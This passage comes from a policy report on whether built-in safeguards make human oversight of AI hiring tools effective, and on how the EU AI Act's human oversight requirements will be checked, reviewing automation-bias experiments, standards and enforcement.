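The government created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have people close to the aircraft write them. He preferred the name "risk case" because it directs attention to what could go wrong. A provider that sets out to prove its gate satisfies Article 14 may likewise miss problems it would find by asking how a recruiter could approve a bad rejection.

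### Measurement, access and follow-up

The five cases differ in what people measured, what outsiders could examine and what happened after the first approval:

| Case | Results measured | What outside checkers examined | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution plans | Toxic releases, as reported by plants | In Massachusetts, the plan itself | Plants kept reporting, but the added benefit disappeared after six years |
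| US meat and poultry plants | *Salmonella* in government samples | Daily operations, but rarely the quality of the plan | Inspectors stayed on site |
| Facebook, 2012 order | Operation of the company's listed controls | Management's description and the controls it listed | A new assessment every two years |
| PIP implants | None by the certifier on the implants | Documents and the factory, on announced visits | Eight visits in ten years |
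| Nimrod safety case | Estimated risks, many left open or unclassified | Reports that the adviser did not study properly | A duct failure in 2004 did not lead to an adequate review |

In both successes, someone tracked a measure close to the harm the rule was meant to reduce. In the three failures, checkers looked at documents, procedures or estimates. The contrast is suggestive, but it partly reflects how the cases came to light. Researchers can identify a success only where data exist, while a disaster reveals a failure even if no one was measuring. Many firms with privacy programmes, certificates and safety cases never cause a scandal, so these five examples cannot show how often such structures fail.

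Independent access is less clearly linked to success. Massachusetts kept firms' plans confidential, yet Bennear still found an effect across the states with planning laws. Access also did not help with the Nimrod, because QinetiQ could have studied the reports properly but did not. More access would probably have mattered for Facebook and PIP. PwC started from Facebook management's account, and TÜV Rheinland did not look at PIP's invoices.

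One possible explanation is that access matters most when a firm has something to hide. Firms that benefit from their own plans, as some chemical users did by saving materials, may act with little outside pressure. An employer that bought a screening tool to save recruiters' time would gain less from learning that recruiters need to spend more time on each application.

The checker's incentives matter too. Coglianese and Lazer note that private auditors probably have some reason to be lenient with the clients who pay them. At the Harvard conference described by Coglianese and Nash, three researchers proposed compulsory insurance combined with inspections by the insurer, which would lose money if it overlooked a risk. That might suit accidents that lead to large claims, but it would work less well for recruitment, where a wrongly rejected applicant seldom knows enough to make a claim. It also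 would not have solved the Nimrod problem, since the Ministry of Defence was QinetiQ's client and had every reason to want an honest answer.

Regular follow-up helps only if it can change the original judgment. Assessors reviewed Facebook repeatedly and certifiers visited PIP repeatedly, but each time they asked much the same questions in much the same way. US meat inspectors were on site every day but still could not judge the plans. The reforms after the Facebook and PIP failures therefore added supervision and changed the type of check. Assessors had to gather their own facts, and certifiers had to arrive unannounced and test products.

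Follow-up also depends on warnings from outside. Surgeons noticed that PIP implants were rupturing, and the burst duct gave the Nimrod's managers a visible sign of trouble. Under the Court's ruling in *Schmitt*, a certifier's duty to investigate grew once it had such evidence of a defect. Human oversight of recruitment produces few such warnings, so nobody may ever report a wrongful rejection unless the employer or provider looks for one.

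## Whether built-in safeguards make human overseers effective

If outsiders rarely learn of a wrongful rejection, an employer depends on its recruiters to catch the tool's mistakes. Oversight-by-design products include features meant to help, such as approval steps, explanations, confidence scores, warnings and enforced delays. In experiments, some of these features helped people find certain kinds of error, many had no clear effect, and a few made people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

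In an influential early experiment in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge how accurate the algorithm was. The score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. These results are not direct evidence of how judges behave, but later experiments with other tasks often found similar problems. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

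In 2022, Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people could not do what most of these policies expected. Green therefore proposed shifting the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan. An article in The Parliament Magazine similarly argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight.

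### Recruiters and a discriminatory AI

The experiment closest to CV screening comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed addition and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

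A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. Both AIs came with an explanation of how each characteristic affected the grade. The researchers also warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

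The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Neither AI influenced them strongly, since even an applicant with a much better grade was chosen only about 55% of the time. Still, while professionals who decided alone favoured women, those using the fair AI showed no gender preference and those using the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, partly because German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

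The explanation and the warning did not prevent discrimination, but everyone who used the generic AI received both, so the experiment can't show whether either reduced it somewhat. The participants also had a financial incentive to follow the AI, because most would have earned more by following either AI every time. A recruiter whose manager rewards quick, successful hires may have a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

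The experiment gives some support to technical design, though not to the design of oversight features. Removing gender and nationality from the hiring model reduced gender bias but lowered the model's accuracy from about 91% to 85%. The EU Policy Lab's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A provider could build this feedback into its product.

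American participants in a University of Washington experiment also tended to adopt the AI's bias. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and the candidates' names and affiliations signalled their race. The researchers simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test. A provider could add such a test cheaply, but most of the bias would remain. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, said the team worked in a laboratory because access to real hiring data is "almost impossible".

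### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it can also make a mistake look reasonable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in five experiments with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. This suggests that a CV-screening tool should help if it shows the recruiter that it failed to recognise a particular degree, because the recruiter can confirm this in seconds. If it only labels the applicant a weak match for the role, the recruiter has to read the whole CV to check.

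*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that when the AI was wrong, participants who saw its written reasoning were significantly more likely to be wrong too. The reasoning accounted for about 9% of the variation in over-reliance that other factors left unexplained. Highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect, and people who received no suggestions made fewer of the AI's mistakes.

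*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that different explanations from a language model changed how often participants followed its predictions, but did not make them more accurate or better at judging their own accuracy. Participants could partly tell good predictions from bad ones, especially when they saw no explanation. The article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people learned how an algorithm worked and used it for several rounds, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

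There is little evidence that displaying an AI's uncertainty helps. A review of research on reliance, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists it among the measures with no effect. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI began with words such as "I'm not sure, but". The benefit depended on the phrasing, so a provider could not assume that a percentage beside each applicant's score would have the same effect.

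### Approval steps, forced questions and delays

In most of these experiments, participants already had to make their own choice, or else accept or reject the AI's proposal, so they missed mistakes despite a step much like an approval gate. Designers have tried to make approval more demanding with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people and make them think before continuing. For example, reviewers may have to record their own judgment before they see the AI's, or answer questions before approving.

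In an often-cited 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants disliked the most effective designs, which makes those designs harder to sell. Later results have been less consistent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists forcing functions among the methods with positive effects, but *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias.

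*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of making people answer questions before giving a verdict on an AI's work. The 214 online participants in the UK and the US each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Of these participants, 45 answered questions about the plan's assumptions, 50 considered what would happen if a key step changed, and 59 did both. A control group of 60 faced no questions.

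People who examined the assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered a changed step accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant but small (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), and neither group differed significantly from the control group. According to the paper's abstract, questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the evidence shows only that they worked better than the other kind of question.

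The accuracy result is even less secure. In the raw figures, people who examined assumptions judged the work most accurately. But after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, that group had less than half the control group's odds of judging correctly. This reversal makes the finding a poor basis for a product claim. Customer satisfaction would also be a poor guide, because participants found the questions about a changed step more helpful but performed worse with them.

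Some approval screens make disagreeing harder than agreeing. A tool may let a recruiter approve a rejection with one click but require a written reason for overriding it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar imbalance with 2,784 online workers in the US. The workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the other half also had to enter the correct value.

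Workers who had to supply the value corrected fewer figures and missed more errors, but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis. Whether the extra work is harmful therefore depends on which mistake is worse. If a wrongful rejection is worse than an unnecessary second look, a provider should avoid making overrides laborious. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because the workers were already trying.

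The type of error mattered much more than any of these arrangements. Workers caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. A recruiter might likewise notice that the tool has recorded a date incorrectly but miss that it has misclassified a foreign qualification.

There is little direct evidence on enforced delays. One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs made people wait before they saw the AI's recommendation, which gave them time to form their own view. An oversight product would more likely freeze the approval button after showing the recommendation, and a recruiter could spend the wait looking at something else. In the emissions experiment, workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly. Those who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better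 in the adjusted analysis, but that may be because careful people work slowly, so forcing others to slow down may not make them careful.

### Warnings and clearer review screens

Warnings look more promising, at least for errors that software can detect. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote code for them. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail visibly, and sometimes had a defect that no check caught.

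Participants readily recognised faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many did run checks, but these were generic and could not have revealed the problem. Some found evidence of the defect and misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, several said they noticed that they had stopped paying attention only after something went visibly wrong. One said that a reference to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

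This is good evidence for building in automatic checks, because a visible failure shows people where to look. But a screen that shows no problems may also make people less alert to errors the developer did not anticipate.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent's work easier to review. They began with Magentic-UI, a research system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It already had many features that oversight products advertise, letting users edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and read a record of every step.

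Twelve employees of a large technology company tried it on three tasks. Working with the agent, they got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to compare aquarium ticket prices. Participants found the agent's record of its actions long and repetitive. One participant read there that the agent had added three items to an online order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

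The researchers then tested three shorter summaries with another 12 people. Participants caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. The group caught the most errors with a summary of what the task required. The researchers used this summary as the basis for a new interface, which also stated the agent's assumptions.

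In the final study, again with 12 people, the new interface helped participants find errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Accuracy barely changed (0.18 of a standard deviation). When participants missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85 of a standard deviation). With so few people, these estimates are imprecise. Still, a seller could truthfully advertise faster review based on such a result, even if customers caught no more errors and trusted the wrong answers more.

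### Experts and real work

Most of the participants in these experiments were not experts doing their own jobs, so they may have made more mistakes than experts would at work. Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

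Recommendations may also change how much evidence experts require before saying yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates this threshold from people's ability to tell two kinds of case apart. Experts were better than novices at telling the cases apart, but recommendations lowered both groups' thresholds equally. Accuracy can stay the same when the threshold drops, so a test that reports only accuracy would miss the change.

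People's attitudes to AI also matter. In the emissions experiment, workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, and attitude predicted performance better than demographics did. A review of medical research, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that clinicians' prior attitudes and the correctness of the AI had more consistent effects than clinicians' expertise or the AI's explanations. Employers could consider attitudes to AI when choosing overseers.

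Some evidence suggests that people are more careful in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four studies that found no bias had used experts on tasks that matched their jobs, whereas many of the others had used online workers who gain by finishing quickly. The few studies that did find the bias among experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of it. These are few studies, and the radiologists are a clear counterexample, although they too were responding to a simulated system.

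*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors received information that a chatbot had prepared before the consultation. A computer program could hardly distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors who had received no such information, which suggests they did not simply copy the chatbot. The comparison does not show whether they would have noticed a serious mistake by the chatbot. Automation bias appears to vary with the setting, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a provider cannot assume that a feature that worked in one workplace will work in another.

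### Workload and job design

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar, that explains why interface features have such uneven effects. It counts oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. Like automation bias, effectiveness depends on the overseers and their working conditions as well as on the interface.

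The framework also divides the work among several people. In its hospital example, an AI flags possible bleeding in brain scans. The doctor on duty interprets each scan, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's performance. This could reveal a pattern of errors that no single doctor would notice, but it works only if the hospital gives the senior radiologist time to audit and a way to reach the doctors on duty. Gaube and colleagues synthesize existing research and do not test whether hospitals that follow their framework catch more errors.

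In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they learned where the AI tended to fail or concentrated on borderline grades.

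In the four workshops, participants said they needed a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other overseers and the AI. An interface can help with all of these. A grading tool could mark borderline cases, for example, or let overseers discuss them. But the researchers did not measure whether a tool that met these needs would help overseers find more errors.

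The employer sets the workload, but the provider has some influence over it because some systems need less checking than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An employer could use the time saved to have the remaining cases examined more carefully or to give each reviewer more cases.

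Long periods of oversight may also weaken the skills overseers need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that as automation improves, people get less practice at the work and are less prepared for the rare cases when they have to intervene. A recruiter who has spent two years approving a tool's proposals may have lost some skill at reading CVs. The employer could have recruiters assess some applications without the tool, but that would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

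The best evidence on oversight as a long-term job comes from a university statistics course. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months. Alongside their teaching, the tutors reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students and commented on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

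In the ninth week, the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share interesting ones with colleagues and send messages to students. Tutors also received feedback on their comments, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had written. The filter made the work more stimulating, and sharing created a sense of community. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery.

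The researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to separate the effect of the new features from the effect of the tutors' growing experience. After the redesign, the tutors still complained that they did not know whether their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues concluded that no interface could fix this. The lecturer had wanted to assess the quality of the tutors' comments before using them to change the assistant, so their corrections had changed nothing for the first two months.

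## How compliance will be checked under the AI Act

The provider of a CV-screening tool could run experiments like these on its own product, but it doesn't have to show the results to anyone outside the company before selling the tool. For most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider itself decides whether its system meets the AI Act's requirements. An authority may examine that decision later, after a complaint or an incident, or may never examine it.

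### The provider's own assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. Article 43, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, prescribes "internal control" for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. This procedure does not involve a notified body.

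Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that it designed the system as the documentation describes. The documentation must include an assessment of the human oversight measures that Article 14 calls for. The maker of the CV-screening tool therefore has to justify its sales claim in the documentation, which should explain how the approval gate and the rest of the design let a recruiter understand the tool and question and reverse its output.

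The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the system. It must keep the file for ten years. For a buyer of a CV-screening tool, the marking means only that the provider has declared the tool compliant.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems. A provider may use internal control for these only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the European Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise a notified body must assess its quality management system and technical documentation. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the assessment required by the product's own legislation must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

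The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses. When deciding this, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Outside assessment would help only if assessors looked beyond the paperwork, which the notified body for the PIP breast implants failed to do.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An update that lets recruiters approve 50 rejections with one click could well count, because it changes how easily they can examine each case. Adding the feature later would not count if the provider had planned it and included it in the first assessment.

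The Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission narrow the human oversight duty for regulated products. The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15, among others, where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. Some medical device makers may therefore have to follow device law instead of parts of Article 14. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still have to assign capable people to oversee the device.

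### What a cited standard would change

Providers do not have to follow harmonised standards, but they have a strong reason to. Under Article 40(1), following a cited standard gives a high-risk system the presumption of conformity. Public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. A provider that does not follow the standard must explain in its quality management system how it complies by other means.

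Following a cited standard is the most likely way for a design claim to become acceptable in law. If a standard specified how an override must work and the CV-screening tool followed it, an authority would have to presume that the override satisfied the corresponding part of Article 14. The authority could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that recruiters could not use the override in practice, but the provider would not have to prove compliance first. Whether the provider needed any evidence about recruiters' behaviour would depend on the standard.

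The presumption would cover only what the standard covers. If a standard covered stop controls thoroughly but left out part of what overseers need to understand, the provider would have to prove compliance on the missing part itself. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the Act, so a buyer can check what a claim of compliance with the standard covers. The Commission also reviews each standard's content before citing it, and Article 43 covers cases where it cites one with restrictions.

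Following a cited standard would not establish that a deployer has met its duty under Article 26. The presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) applies to AI systems and covers the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. Article 26 is in Section 3. If an employer bought a tool that followed every clause of the standard but assigned it to an untrained recruiter, it could not rely on the presumption to show that it had met its own duty.

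The Digital Omnibus amended Article 40(2) to have the Commission request standards that facilitate a presumption of conformity with both sections. Osborne Clarke notes that it is unclear how much of the old paragraph the new wording replaces. However, paragraph 1, which creates the presumption for high-risk systems, still refers only to Section 2, while paragraph 2 concerns what the Commission should request. This weakens any argument by a seller that a standard can now cover deployers too.

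It is easy to overstate what a standard does, as happened with EN 18286, the first written for the Act. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards bodies drafting the AI standards, describes it as a standard for providers' quality management systems. On 23 July 2026, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, said the standard could help organisations "embed human oversight within AI systems, whilst providing presumption of conformity" with the Act. The standard created no presumption at that time, because the Official Journal did not cite it until 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

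The citation does not make BSI's sentence reliable either. A quality management system governs how a company works, and a well-run company can still sell a tool that shows recruiters only a score. Following EN 18286 therefore does not show that a seller's approval screen satisfies Article 14.

If standards arrive too late or deal poorly with fundamental rights, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself, provided it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. These specifications create the same presumption of conformity as standards, but providers have less freedom to depart from them, because a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

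### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, would matter most to sellers of oversight products. In December 2025, Spain's supervisory agency still referred to a single draft, prEN 18229-1, that covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By the end of May 2026, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* covered only logging, and human oversight had its own draft.

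DIN, the German standards body, published the new draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). There has been no sign of a final version since. The British consultation page, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, shows the number of comments, four, but not their text. The page describes the document as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which under the Act are mainly providers.

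The contents list that DIN has published gives the subjects of the clauses:

- Under risk management, the draft deals with risk scenarios, the time available to react, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload and conflict.
- It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring.
- For measures that the provider leaves to deployers, it has clauses on the conditions for doing so, on notifications and on limits to the remaining risk.
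- On automation bias, it has one clause about awareness and another about testing.
- It deals separately with disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and with bringing the system to a safe state.
- For remote biometric identification, its subjects include technical prevention of unreviewed identifications, and the independence and competence of reviewers.

These titles show what the drafters considered, but not what they would require. European standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for permission, and a contents list includes none of these words. A clause called "Testing for automation bias" could require every provider to test its product on typical users, or only recommend that some providers do so. Laux and Ruschemeier doubted that standards bodies would make such tests compulsory for every high-risk system.

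The page numbers give a rough idea of the clauses' length. Both automation bias clauses fit on one page of a document of about 29 pages, while the clauses on biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26. A short clause can still be demanding, but it probably doesn't set out a detailed test method.

Many oversight products are built around prior approval, but none of the draft's three categories of measure is called that. Approval gates may still be covered, either as one way to disregard an output or as part of a measure with another name, and the biometric clauses clearly concern review before anyone acts.

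The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that, under exceptional measures from October 2025, the standards bodies can publish key drafts without a final formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. The Commission must then review the text. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. If the oversight standard moved as fast, a version finished by late summer 2027 could have legal effect when the duties for listed uses begin that December. But one standard is weak evidence for that schedule, and the logging draft reached its public enquiry in May 2026, more than 15 months later than planned.

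Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process for writing the standards. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to ensure greater openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

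The concern resembles Edelman's account of American employers, whose own procedures gradually came to define what the law required of them. Experts from industry help write the AI standards, and citing a standard would give their view of adequate oversight legal force much sooner than American courts gave it to employers' procedures. However, the Commission must compare a standard with the Act before citing it, a safeguard that Edelman's employers did not face. How well this works depends on whether the Commission's reviewers ask for evidence that the prescribed measures help people catch errors.

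### What Spain's agency asks for

Until a standard is ready, AESIA's non-binding guide is one of the few signs of what a regulator might expect. It came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies worked with technical advisers and potential supervisory authorities. The agency intends to revise it as standards and Commission guidelines appear, and the December 2025 version predates the Digital Omnibus.

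AESIA assigns tasks to both the provider and the deployer. The provider builds the interface, supplies manuals and implements the technical means to stop the system. The deployer decides how much autonomy the system has in its business and adapts the provider's governance rules to its organisation. The deployer should also run acceptance tests to confirm that the product supports the Act's requirements. An employer that followed this advice would test an approval gate rather than simply accept the supplier's assurance about it.

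Training should end with an evaluation of whether people understood it. The system should record both its proposal and what the person finally did. Whatever its level of autonomy, it also needs a way to shut down at once, though the organisation can still have a continuity plan for the work the system supports. For a recruiter, this would mean that stopping the tool must not leave applicants without a way to get a decision.

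The guide is stricter about arrangements than about evidence. It ends with a list of 32 items that organisations can document, mostly manuals, requirements documents and governance models. For the "forced error" mode, which tests whether staff notice deliberate mistakes, the list includes manuals describing the function but not the test results.

An employer could therefore complete the list without recording how many planted errors its recruiters caught. But the guide tells deployers to analyse people's responses in these exercises, so an inspector could reasonably ask for them. It does not specify what share of errors would be acceptable. A regulator that relied on the list alone could end up in the same position as the American meat inspectors.

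There is still no sign of the Commission's own guidelines on the high-risk requirements.

### Inspections and fines

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026. They will therefore have some practice before the human oversight duty applies.

A market surveillance authority may learn about a bad oversight design from complaints or incident reports. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has breached the Act can complain to the authority. Providers must report serious incidents, which include infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Discriminatory rejections by a CV-screening tool could qualify, but the provider could report them only if someone noticed the discrimination and traced it to the tool.

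If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must supply the information and documents needed to demonstrate conformity, and any logs under its control. General EU product law also lets authorities inspect without warning and obtain products under a cover identity. An inspector could set up the CV-screening tool, feed it applications with known errors and see what a recruiter would see. That would be a better check than reading the provider's file, though it would still show little about how a recruiter uses the tool when tired after a long day.

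If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, Article 79 requires the authority to order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 82 also lets an authority demand action over a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that followed every clause of a cited standard could therefore avoid a finding of breach and still have to change its product.

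Article 99 sets the maximum fines. Providers can be fined for breaching their obligations under Article 16, which include making sure that a system meets all the requirements in Section 2. Article 14 is one of those requirements, though Article 99 does not list it separately. Deployers can be fined for breaching their obligations under Article 26. In both cases, the limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%.

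For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million would face a maximum fine of €600,000 for selling a tool that nobody could oversee properly, while a large company would face a maximum of at least €15 million. Many sellers of oversight products are probably closer in size to the start-up. Those that only supply a component to another company's system may face no fine under these provisions, because the provisions do not list them.

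Good design can still help a company after an authority has found a breach. The authority must consider the technical and organisational measures the company took, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently, when setting a fine. A working gate and a record of serious testing might reduce the penalty even if the authority considered the oversight ineffective.

How often authorities will check compliance is harder to predict. Article 70 requires member states to give them enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. An authority could also hire or consult experts in psychology or interface design, but the list does not include those fields and so does not require it to.

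### Who has to prove what, and when

The AI Act borrows more from product safety law than from the GDPR, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out. This changes both the moment at which a firm has to justify its safeguards and what helps it to do so:

| | Controller under the GDPR | Provider under the AI Act | Deployer under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale or use | Builds in safeguards, usually without outside approval | Assesses its own system for most listed uses | Assigns capable overseers |
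| When an authority asks | Must demonstrate compliance | Must demonstrate conformity | Has no equally explicit duty to demonstrate compliance |
| Help from a certificate or standard | Approved certification is one element of the evidence | An authority must disprove conformity, as far as a cited standard reaches | None under Article 40(1) |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover under Article 25 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

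Controllers mostly had to defend their safeguards after something had gone wrong, whereas a provider under the AI Act must prepare that defence before the first sale. This should make the provider think about oversight earlier, but it is assessing a product it wants to sell, and its file will contain the tests it chose to run. When an authority examines that file after a complaint, the two regimes may work in much the same way.

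The difference would be greatest if the Official Journal cited a standard on human oversight, because a provider that followed it would have a legal presumption of compliance. Meta could tell the Irish authority that its limits on scraping were industry best practice, but that gave it no such presumption. Without a cited standard, a provider that relied on an approval gate would probably be closer to Meta's position, and would also have to meet Article 14's specific requirements for what overseers must be able to do.

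Some deployers will have to explain their human oversight without being asked. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight, and they must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A private employer with a CV-screening tool generally has no such obligation, so an authority may not learn how its recruiters oversee the tool until somebody complains.

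The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a data protection authority can still ask that employer to show what its recruiter did. The provider's CE marking and any presumption of conformity under Article 40 would not be evidence of the recruiter's actions.

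## What separates a credible claim from a hollow one

A CV-screening tool can carry a CE marking, and the employer can keep complete records, while recruiters miss most of the tool's mistakes. A buyer, auditor or inspector who wants to know whether a particular product's claim holds can ask six questions:

- Which duty does the seller say the product meets, and is it the provider's or the deployer's?
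- Which error should the safeguard stop?
- Can anyone bypass the safeguard or switch it off?
- Has anyone measured how many errors people catch with it in real use?
- Could an outsider repeat the measurement?
- What happens when the results get worse?

An assessor can usually answer the questions about duty, error and bypass from documents and a test copy of the software, but the other questions require evidence about how people behave at work.

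### Duty, error and bypass

A buyer can test the claim that "recruiters can reverse every recommendation before the applicant hears of it," which clearly concerns the provider's duty to make overriding possible. A promise of "human oversight under the AI Act" is too vague to test until the seller adds such detail.

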